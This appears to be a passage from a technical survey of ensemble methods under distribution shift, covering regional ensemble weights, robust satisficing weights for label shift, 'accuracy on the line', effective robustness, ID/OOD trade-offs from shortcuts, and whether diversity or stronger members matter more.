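$$D = \min_{w}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w^\top q(x))^2\big]-\min_{w_1,\dots,w_J}\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_{\pi(x)}^\top q(x))^2\big]$$

where $q(x)$ lists the members' predictions, $\pi(x)$ is the region that input $x$ falls in, and each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one. With perfect knowledge, $D$ can't be negative, because all regions could use the same weights. In practice it can be, because the builder has to estimate more weights from the same few labels.

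Disagreement between members doesn't determine $D$. Suppose two models count the birds in photographs of a flock. The first is exact by day and four too high at dusk, while the second is four too high by day and exact at dusk. The best fixed weights are equal and give a squared error of 4, which separate weights for day and dusk reduce to 0. Now suppose instead that the first model is always two too high and the second always two too low. They still differ by four birds on every photograph, but equal weights already give the exact count, so separate weights can't improve it.

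Zhou and Lin tested this on 12 dataset-shift pairs, including shifts in time, place and type of input. Each collection had five kinds of model, such as a random forest and a small neural network, trained only on the original data. They had 512 labelled examples from the new distribution and grouped them into eight regions by their inputs. They used 205 of these labels to estimate $D$, always fitting the weights on one part and measuring the error on another. Then they compared several predictors of the actual gain on separate test data.

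| Predictor | Rank correlation with the gain |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate of $D$, fitted and tested on different labels | 0.98 |
| Increase in error after the shift | 0.66 |
| Estimate of $D$, fitted and tested on the same labels | 0.36 |
| Disagreement between members | 0.02 |

The first correlation is high partly because the estimate is a small trial run of the same comparison. The correlation fell to 0.83 when Zhou and Lin added four more pairs. But the estimate also corrected their prediction of little or no gain for a dataset on gas-turbine emissions, which had the largest gain of all.

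The gain in the last row is over an ensemble with good fixed weights, not over a single model, so it doesn't mean that diversity is useless. In an artificial version of the task, Zhou and Lin varied the general diversity of the members directly. More diversity lowered the lowest possible error by 0.058 with fixed weights but by only 0.022 with regional weights. General diversity mostly improved the plain average and left less for regional weights to add. Regional weights helped only when the damage from the shift differed between regions and a different member escaped it in each. When both conditions held, the error fell by 0.091; otherwise it hardly changed.

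More labels also helped. In the artificial task, 64 labels reduced the error by only 0.005 and 1,024 labels by 0.098, and the gain became substantial somewhere between 128 and 256. On four new datasets of real data, Zhou and Lin fitted six alternatives to fixed weights in each of 12 runs. Of these 72 alternatives, 40 would have increased the error, and one would have made it 30 times as large. They therefore switched to an alternative only if it was clearly better on labels they had set aside, which happened in two runs and cut the error by 11% and 16%.

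### Choosing weights for an unknown shift

Even without labels from the new setting, a builder can choose weights that limit the damage from a range of possible shifts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) does this for label shift, where how common each class is changes but the inputs within each class stay the same. For example, a test set might have many more birds than the training set but the same kinds of bird photograph.

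The builder first sets an acceptable ID loss, $\tau$. The method then looks for weights $w$ with the lowest fragility, which is the smallest $\kappa \ge 0$ that satisfies

$$R(w,q) \le \tau+\kappa\,K(q\,\|\,q_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{for every class mix } q$$

$R$ is the ensemble's expected loss, $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the original class mix, and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

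For example, suppose half of the original photographs show birds, and an ensemble has a loss of 0.4 on birds and 0.1 on everything else. Its ID loss is 0.25. If the builder accepts a loss of 0.3, the fragility is 0.208, which is determined by a class mix with about 81% birds. If the share of birds rises to 90%, the divergence is 0.368 and the bound is $0.3+0.208\times0.368=0.377$, slightly above the true loss of 0.37.

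The method finds the weights by repeatedly computing the most damaging class mix for the current weights, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on that mix. Cetinkaya and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to weights that no small change improves to first order.

The guarantee covers any change in the class mix, including ones that never occurred in training. It does not cover shifts that change the loss within a class, such as birds at dusk. It limits the Brier score rather than the error rate, and it relies on the loss for each class, which the builder must estimate from a finite sample.

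In experiments that went beyond what the theorem covers, Cetinkaya and colleagues combined the class probabilities of eight language models on four text tasks. For SST-5 (the sentiment of film reviews) and TREC (types of question), they made the class on which the models did worst more and more common. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and the HuffPost task is to identify the topic of news headlines from later years than the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent under the most severe label shift for SST-5 and TREC, for the worst-served demographic group in CivilComments, and for the worst year in HuffPost.

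| Weights | SST-5 | TREC | CivilComments | HuffPost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average training loss | 28.3 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| Lowest loss on the worst group (GroupDRO) | 32.5 | 69.9 | 57.7 | 75.6 |
| Lowest fragility | 36.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 77.2 |

Equal weights reached only 25.1% on SST-5 and 61.7% on TREC. The gains were largest on these two tasks, but at the most severe shift the test set contains only the hardest class. An ensemble that always predicted that class would score 100%, so the result partly reflects how readily each ensemble predicts it. On HuffPost, two other methods came within 0.2 points.

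The ensemble's gain over the best single language model was also mostly small. Averaged over all levels of shift, the ensemble scored 40.3% on SST-5, compared with 39.9% for the best model, and 74.1% on TREC, compared with 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose by 0.5 points on CivilComments and 0.6 on HuffPost.

The builder uses the acceptable loss $\tau$ to set how much ID accuracy to give up. On SST-5, raising $\tau$ to about 0.9 made the ensemble much more accurate under the most severe shift but less accurate when the class mix stayed the same.

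## Whether lower in-distribution accuracy buys robustness

On many datasets, the models that are most accurate on in-distribution (ID) data are also the most accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so accepting lower ID accuracy doesn't improve OOD accuracy. To find out how often it does, researchers train hundreds or thousands of models and plot each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

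### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made such plots with more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on one and tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers and differed in seed, settings, training time and amount of data.

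The relation between two accuracies has to curve somewhere, because neither can exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore converted every accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, the points for most pairs of datasets lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in converted OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

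| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained networks | Photographs from new camera positions | 0.881 | 66 |
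| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from new camera positions | 0.536 | 63 |

Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. OOD accuracy was often well below ID accuracy but could still be predicted from it. On CIFAR-10, changing the settings, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data only moved a model along the line. Ensembles usually fall on the same line as single models.

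The linear trend was weak or missing in some cases. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that it varied most in the directions in which the images vary most.

### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the inputs in each class are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, this gives

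$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$. The last term is then close to zero, so all classifiers lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, for example, an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 87.5%, and 85% corresponds to 76.6%.

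The argument holds only if $\Delta$ is unrelated to the features the models use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$. A shift that reverses a shortcut has much the same effect. If the link between blue and birds reverses, the last term is large and negative for the bird classifiers that rely most on blue.

### Effective robustness

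A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. If $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line for ordinary models, then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b\big)$$

With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If the model's actual OOD accuracy is 85%, its effective robustness is 3.5 percentage points.

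A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on OOD data than an ordinary model. Suppose diversity training produces a member with 85% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 76.6% OOD accuracy, so the member's effective robustness is 3.4 points, but an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would get 81.5% OOD. Giving up those five ID points improves OOD accuracy only if effective robustness rises by more than 4.9 points, the difference between the line's predictions at 90% and 85% ID accuracy.

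Pre-training sometimes raises effective robustness. In the 2021 experiments, networks pre-trained on ImageNet lay above the CIFAR-10 line without any training on CIFAR-10, but fine-tuned networks lay on it. Andreassen and colleagues found the same year that pre-trained networks gain accuracy but lose effective robustness during fine-tuning.

### A trade-off that ordinary seeds hid

A survey can miss a trade-off if its models don't differ in the right way. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for a trade-off on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds and froze everything except the last layer. They then retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also retrained it with the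 gradient penalty, 24 models at a time, which gave about 24,000 more models.

Among ordinary models built on the same frozen network, the new seeds made little difference. Longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy, but this pattern was easy to miss because the ID accuracies were so close together. The diversity-trained models covered a much wider range, which made the pattern obvious. On some networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the model with the best ID accuracy was not the best on OOD data.

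Teney and colleagues present these results as scatter plots, without a table of the differences in accuracy. In each of the four main plots, the ID axis runs from 70% to 100% and the OOD axis covers 25 percentage points, for example from 55% to 80%. Giving up ID accuracy could therefore have raised OOD accuracy by at most about 25 percentage points, and probably much less, because that range includes models that were poor on both kinds of data.

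The trade-off disappeared when they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a vertical band, with nearly equal ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. A large survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same band and reported no trade-off on any dataset.

Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets, using only ordinary training and standard adjustments such as balancing the classes. They recorded accuracy after every pass through the data.

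| Dataset | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Subject of research abstracts, other years | Inverse |
| Waterbirds, worst group | Inverse |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Inverse after fine-tuning, hardly any trade-off with a frozen network |
| Yearbook portraits, other years | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions, other years | Mostly positive |

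The plot for the abstracts covers only ten percentage points on each axis. On Waterbirds with a frozen network, the ID axis runs from 87% to 97% and the worst-group axis from 52% to 88%. Worst-group accuracy is designed to expose shortcuts, so even if it falls as ID accuracy rises, average OOD accuracy may not. The abstracts are better evidence that the trade-off occurs under natural shifts, because models were scored on average accuracy and the test abstracts differ from the training data only in when people wrote them.

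The trade-off isn't a fixed property of a dataset either. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17 beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiments. Those methods use side information in the form of added knowledge about the task.

### The price of dropping a shortcut

Suppose a classifier that relies on a bird's outline labels 85% of photographs correctly, both before and after a distribution shift. A classifier that relies on the sky labels 95% correctly before the shift but only 50% after it. Switching from the sky classifier to the outline classifier lowers ID accuracy by 10 points and raises OOD accuracy by 35. The better choice depends on how many of the photographs are shifted.

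| Share of shifted photographs | Sky classifier | Outline classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 85% |
| 22% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 85% |
| 100% | 50% | 85% |

If the switch costs $L$ points on familiar photographs and gains $G$ points on shifted ones, it pays when the share of shifted photographs exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L+G} = \frac{10}{10+35} \approx 22\%$$

If the shift reversed the relation, so that the sky classifier was right only 5% of the time, the threshold would fall to 11%. If it were still right 80% of the time, the threshold would rise to 67%. At 90%, switching would never raise overall accuracy, because the sky classifier would still be the better one on shifted photographs. The ranking by ID accuracy is wrong for shifted photographs only if the sky classifier's accuracy on them falls below 85%.

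A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has almost the same structure. Predicting from shape is about 85% accurate in both training and test, while colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the test. At $p=0.98$, ordinary training reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data. At these figures, switching to shape would raise overall accuracy if more than about a sixth of the cases were shifted.

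Averaging the two bird classifiers would not help. If each classifier's confidence matches its ID accuracy, the sky classifier gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and the outline classifier gives its own 0.85. When they disagree, the average probability of the sky classifier's answer is $(0.95+0.15)/2=0.55$. The ensemble therefore always gives the sky classifier's answer and has its accuracy, 95% ID and 50% OOD.

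The same two features can produce either a rising or a falling line, depending on how the classifiers differ. If they differ only in the share $s$ of photographs for which they use the sky rather than the outline, their ID accuracy is $85+10s$ percent and their OOD accuracy is $85-35s$ percent, so OOD accuracy falls 3.5 points for each point of ID accuracy gained. If $s$ is instead fixed at one half and the classifiers differ in quality, with each guessing at random on a share $t$ of photographs, ID accuracy is $90-40t$ percent and OOD accuracy is $67.5-17.5t$ percent, so both fall as $t$ rises. A survey whose models differ mainly in quality can therefore show accuracy on the line even though a shortcut lowers the OOD accuracy of all of them.

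A similar trade-off exists in regression. Teney and colleagues prove that adding a shortcut to a linear model can lower its ID loss and raise its OOD loss if the shortcut changes enough. Suppose the robust features alone leave a squared error of 1, and the shortcut equals the correct answer plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best ID model gives the two equal weight and has an error of 0.5. If the noise variance rises to $v$ after the shift, the error becomes $0.25+0.25v$, which is worse than leaving the shortcut out when $v$ exceeds 3.

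### How selection removes the robust models

Builders usually choose among models, or among stages of one training run, by accuracy on ID validation data. In the bird example, this almost always picks the wrong classifier for the shifted photographs. If the two classifiers make independent errors, the outline classifier would score higher on 200 ID photographs less than once in 1,000 tries. A larger validation set would make the mistake even more likely. On just 20 labelled photographs from the shifted setting, the outline classifier would score higher about 99% of the time.

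The same filter affects research. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of pre-trained networks that kept only the models with the highest ID accuracy, because it could not have found a method that trades ID accuracy for robustness. They also cite a benchmark that found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Every method in it was tuned for ID accuracy and reached 98–99%, so there was little chance of seeing a correlation. DiWA also keeps the parameters with the highest ID validation accuracy from each run, so its DomainBed results can't show what less accurate members would have contributed.

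### Do benchmarks with a straight line test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks can't show whether a model relies on shortcuts. On these benchmarks, ordinary training often gives the best OOD accuracy. They conclude that this happens because the test data don't change the shortcuts enough to hurt models that rely on them, so the result doesn't show that shortcuts rarely matter.

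The earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states one sufficient change, which is that the shortcut's relation to the label reverses or becomes much weaker. In the bird example, a test set where the sky still indicates the right label 90% of the time fails this condition. The sky classifier would score highest on it, even though the test set was supposed to detect reliance on the shortcut. Benchmarks that meet the condition don't show a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

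Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the danger. Many images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. A benchmark in which most patients with collapsed lungs already have tubes would not reveal this failure.

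Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the datasets they checked from DomainBed and WILDS, another collection of benchmarks. They recommend prioritizing datasets that don't show it, and they suggest looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic. Designers can also control the shift themselves, as *SpurAudio* (2026) does in testing models that learn to classify sounds from one or five examples per class. It made the background noise increasingly misleading, and accuracy fell at each step.

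The natural shifts in the 2021 survey are the best reply to this criticism. Satellite images from later years and photographs from new camera positions come from real applications, and nobody chose them to make ID accuracy look good. For a builder who expects that kind of shift, a benchmark on which ID and OOD accuracy fall along a straight line is a fair test, and ID accuracy is the right thing to improve. Such a benchmark is "misspecified" only in the sense that it is unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts. But Miller and colleagues said it was unclear whether raising ID accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

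Preferring datasets where ID and OOD accuracy don't fall on a line would make trade-offs look more common than they are, just as selecting models by ID accuracy makes them look rarer. A dataset can also lack this line without testing for shortcuts, since random noise in CIFAR-10 images was enough to weaken the correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can even make the correlation negative.

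### Failures inside a rising line

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can differ between parts of an OOD test set, though both sides treat the set as a unit. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for parts where models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimisation method to pick the OOD examples that made the correlation as negative as possible. They checked the correlation on models not used in the search, to make sure that the result didn't depend on particular models. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

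| Dataset | All OOD examples | Subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficult images and wrong labels don't explain the result. In TerraIncognita, the method tended to pick partly hidden animals and infrared photographs and to leave out animals in the centre of a daylight photograph. Someone building a model could recognise such conditions in advance.

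A negative correlation doesn't show how much accuracy the better ID models lose. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 in the subset, which contained 77% of them. For the overall relation to be positive, the gain per image on the other 23% has to be at least roughly three times the loss per image in the subset. Choosing models by ID accuracy would still give the best average result on these X-rays, but it would be the wrong choice for many of the patients. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the line is "often" an artifact of mixing different examples, but they soften this to "can be" in the published abstract.

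### When ID accuracy is a safe guide

The evidence supports relying on ID accuracy when the new data come from a repeat of the original collection or from a similar source with the same classes, and under some changes of time and place, as with the satellite images. But ID accuracy isn't a reliable guide under every covariate shift. In Camelyon17, where the slides differ mainly in how hospitals stain and scan them, it barely predicted OOD accuracy. Under correlation shift, ID accuracy becomes misleading once the shortcut is less reliable than the features a robust model would use.

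Builders with unlabelled photographs from the new setting can partly check which case they are in. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree does too, and measuring agreement takes no labels. But this check is weakest against shortcuts, because models that share one still agree after the shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting OOD accuracy without labels and found that they fail when a strong shortcut separates the groups in the data. On the separate classes of PACS, which had no such shortcut, a method based on agreement ranked models well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92. A builder who suspects a shortcut therefore needs at least a few labelled examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

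## Diversity against stronger members

Builders who lack such labels can also ignore diversity and make every member as accurate as possible. Accurate members tend to give the same answers, so the ensemble becomes less diverse, but its error may still be lower. Abe and colleagues tested this idea on a large scale in 2023. They first rewarded or penalised diversity during training, then compared ensembles of networks of different strengths.

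### Rewarding and penalising diversity

The training experiments covered 574 ensembles on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each ensemble had four members (three on ImageNet), all with the same architecture. Two of the architectures were small, including ResNet 8, a convolutional network with eight layers. The others were larger, such as ResNet 18.

The researchers used four measures of diversity in turn. When they used the Jensen gap, the training loss was

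$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \ell(q_i,y)+\gamma\times\text{Jensen gap}$$

At $\gamma=0$, each member minimises its own loss, as in ordinary training. Negative values reward members for differing, and positive values penalise it. At $\gamma=-1$, the members' average loss cancels out and only the ensemble's own loss remains. Below −1, widening the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss could lower the training loss without limit.

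The table shows how many ensembles were more or less accurate than ordinary ones by more than two standard errors.

| Training | Members | Less accurate | No clear change | More accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity rewarded | Small | 12 | 7 | 66 |
| Diversity rewarded | Large | 82 | 38 | 14 |
| Diversity penalised | Small | 46 | 33 | 3 |
| Diversity penalised | Large | 40 | 78 | 37 |

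Rewarding diversity helped 78% of the small-network ensembles and harmed 61% of the large-network ones. The paper also gives 73% for the small networks, which matches its separate counts for the four diversity measures. Each of the four measures harmed at least half of the large-network ensembles. The choice of measure mattered more for small networks. Rewarding variance helped all 20 ensembles, while rewarding a measure that compares each member with the average of the others helped 10 and harmed 11.

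These counts include several values of $\gamma$ for each kind of ensemble, so they depend on which values the researchers tried. They also don't measure how much accuracy changed. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks classified 71.5% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.1% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma=-0.9$. A mild penalty on diversity, $\gamma=0.1$, gave 71.4%. The researchers didn't repeat the ImageNet runs, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

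The pattern seen on in-distribution data also held when the CIFAR-10 ensembles were tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way as the original. Rewarding diversity sharply reduced the accuracy of the large-network ensembles, and penalising it sometimes raised accuracy slightly. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numerical values.

### Why confident members lose by differing

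Abe and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large networks to their confidence. If all members already give the correct class a probability close to 1, they can become more diverse only if at least one becomes less sure of that class. As an example, the table below shows the probabilities that two members give to "bird" for a photograph of a bird.

| Members | Before | After | Ensemble's probability | Ensemble's loss |
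| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.02 → 0.16 |
| Unsure | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

When members are unsure, their probabilities can move in opposite directions without changing the average, but when members are confident, one probability can't rise above 1 to offset a fall in the other.

A penalty could avoid this problem by making members differ only where they would otherwise be wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. The researchers looked at the test images on which diversity training had increased disagreement most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was true of small networks too, but they make fewer confident, correct predictions for diversity training to disrupt. An ImageNet ensemble of ResNet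 50 networks, by contrast, made about 55% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right.

The explanation also implies that large networks can gain from diversity when their outputs have no upper limit, because overestimates can then offset underestimates. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error instead of cross-entropy, rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which makes classifiers less confident, reduced but didn't eliminate the harm from rewarding diversity.

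The Jensen gap term can be harmful even when it doesn't directly push any member into an error. Suppose three members give the correct class a probability of 0.98 and the fourth gives it 0.01. Raising the fourth member's probability to 0.98 lowers the average member loss by 1.15 but the ensemble's loss by only 0.28. As $\gamma$ approaches −1, the training objective therefore rewards correcting a member's serious mistakes much less when the other members are right. If that member makes similar mistakes on new images, the other members may not be right on those images.

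### Better members or more varied ones

Combining different architectures can also produce diversity without a penalty. In the second part of their 2023 study, Abe and colleagues drew more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. Most of the ensembles mixed networks of similar accuracy, and the rest combined copies of one architecture trained with different seeds. The OOD tests were CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but uses images from ImageNet, and ImageNet-C, which adds blur, fog and other artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

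When the average member was equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the ensembles with the lowest loss, both ID and OOD, were the ones with the strongest members, even though these members differed very little. In a hypothetical example, an ensemble with an average member loss of 0.60 and a Jensen gap of 0.15 has a loss of 0.45. An ensemble of stronger members, with an average loss of 0.30, has a loss of only 0.25 even if its gap is 0.05, which is a third of the diversity.

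Whether diversity and accuracy rise together depends on the size of the members. In experiments with ResNets between one sixteenth and four times the standard width, wider members always made a better ensemble. Diversity increased with width among the narrow networks but decreased beyond a certain size, after which all further improvement came from better members. In a simpler kind of classifier, diversity also began to decrease at about the size where a single model could first fit every training example. Random forests did not reach the point where diversity decreases, and the most diverse forest performed best.

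Each mixed ensemble contained networks of similar accuracy, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of adding a weaker but very different model to a strong one.

### One larger network instead of an ensemble

If stronger members matter most, a single large network might do just as well as an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble is more robust than a single network with the same ID accuracy. They compared how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy for ensembles and for single networks, using 137 CIFAR-10 networks, 78 ImageNet networks and ensembles they trained themselves. The two trend lines were almost identical, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles of different architectures followed the same trend.

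Averaging improved OOD accuracy, but only by as much as the higher ID accuracy predicted, so the ensembles had no effective robustness of their own. They had no such advantage in cross-entropy loss or Brier score either, although people often recommend ensembles for the quality of their probabilities on shifted data.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet 18 networks with one wider network, image by image. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet 18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on ID images and 0.76 on OOD images, about as high as for two equally good ensembles, so averaging and widening mostly corrected the same mistakes.

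The same study casts doubt on using disagreement to detect shifted data. Members disagreed more on OOD images, but each member was also less confident in its predictions there. Disagreement was nearly the same on ID and OOD images for which the members had equal confidence. For these ensembles, disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed about shift.

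Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve on a single network, because finding and training a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy. Builders can also train an ensemble's members in parallel. The comparison matched the two options for accuracy, not computation, so it doesn't show which requires less computation.

### Why the two can be equivalent

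Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this equivalence for random-feature models. Such a model computes fixed, randomly chosen features of each input and learns only how to weight them. It is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples, which lets it fit every example exactly.

The average of infinitely many overparameterised models provably gives the same prediction as one model with infinitely many features. The predictions match at every input, so they match on any test distribution, including a shifted one. If training includes a small penalty on large weights, the predictions can differ, but by no more than an amount proportional to the penalty.

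For finite models, the comparison is between $M$ members with $D$ features each and one model with all $MD$ features. If the features follow a normal distribution, their formula for the variance gives

$$\text{var}_{\text{ensemble}}(x)=\frac{C(x)}{M(D-N-1)},\qquad \text{var}_{\text{single}}(x)=\frac{C(x)}{MD-N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $C(x)$ depends on the input but not on the size of the model. With 12 examples and four members of 200 features each, the ensemble's variance is 5% higher than the single model's. With 100 examples, it is 77% higher, because each member now has barely enough features. $C(x)$ grows as inputs become less like the training data, but it does so equally for both, so their ratio is the same on a familiar photograph and a shifted one.

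Since the members' average prediction equals that of the infinitely large model, their disagreement, measured as variance, reflects how far a member's prediction is from a much larger model's. It doesn't necessarily measure how likely that larger model is to be wrong.

Ruben, Tong and colleagues extended the comparison to models with fewer features than examples in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024). Under a standard approximation for large models, they prove that dividing a fixed number of features among more members never lowers the error if the builder chooses the best penalty on large weights each time. Adding members reduces variance, but making one model larger reduces it faster for the same bias.

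How much splitting features among members increases the error depends on the task. When each member has many more features than there are training examples, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features, so splitting increases it little. When members are too small, splitting can increase it a lot. For handwritten digits, the exponents that Ruben and colleagues estimated imply that 100 times as many features would reduce the error by a factor of about 6.6 if they all went into making one model larger, but by about 2.6 if they went into ten times as many members, each ten times as large. Ensembles did have one practical advantage in their experiments, because they came close to their best performance over a wider range of penalties.

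In real networks, training changes the features, so the theorems don't apply directly. Dern and colleagues also compared neural networks on a house-price dataset and found that ensembles and single networks with the same number of parameters had nearly the same error. At an equal number of parameters, four members can each be about half as wide as the single network they replace, because doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters between hidden layers.

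All of these theorems assume that the members differ only by chance. Ruben and colleagues explicitly leave out ensembles whose members specialise, for example because they were trained on different data.

### Members trained in very different ways

The best evidence for diversity among strong models comes from members of this kind. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image models, with differences ranging from the random seed to the training data. They averaged the outputs of a standard ResNet-50, which classified about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly, with those of other models of similar accuracy. The fourth column of the table gives the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly.

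| Second model | Main difference | Its accuracy | Exactly one right | Ensemble accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.9% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Objective and data | 76.6% | 21.4% | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

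CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with text from the web, and the zero-shot versions received no training on ImageNet labels. Adding ALIGN to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy by about seven points, compared with one point for adding a second ResNet-50.

More varied pairs offer more errors to correct, and their averages also corrected a larger share of them. If an ensemble keeps every answer that both members get right, these figures imply that the two ResNet-50s settled about 60% of their differences correctly, while ResNet-50 and ALIGN settled more than 80%. The reason is that very different models tended to be confident on different images. CLIP-S was better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, and each was usually the more confident one when it alone was right. (The researchers had first adjusted every model's confidence to match its accuracy, which they found necessary for the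 best results.)

The models had also learned different features. The researchers combined the features of two networks, kept those that differed most, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the networks differed only in their seeds, but 512 when they were trained on different datasets.

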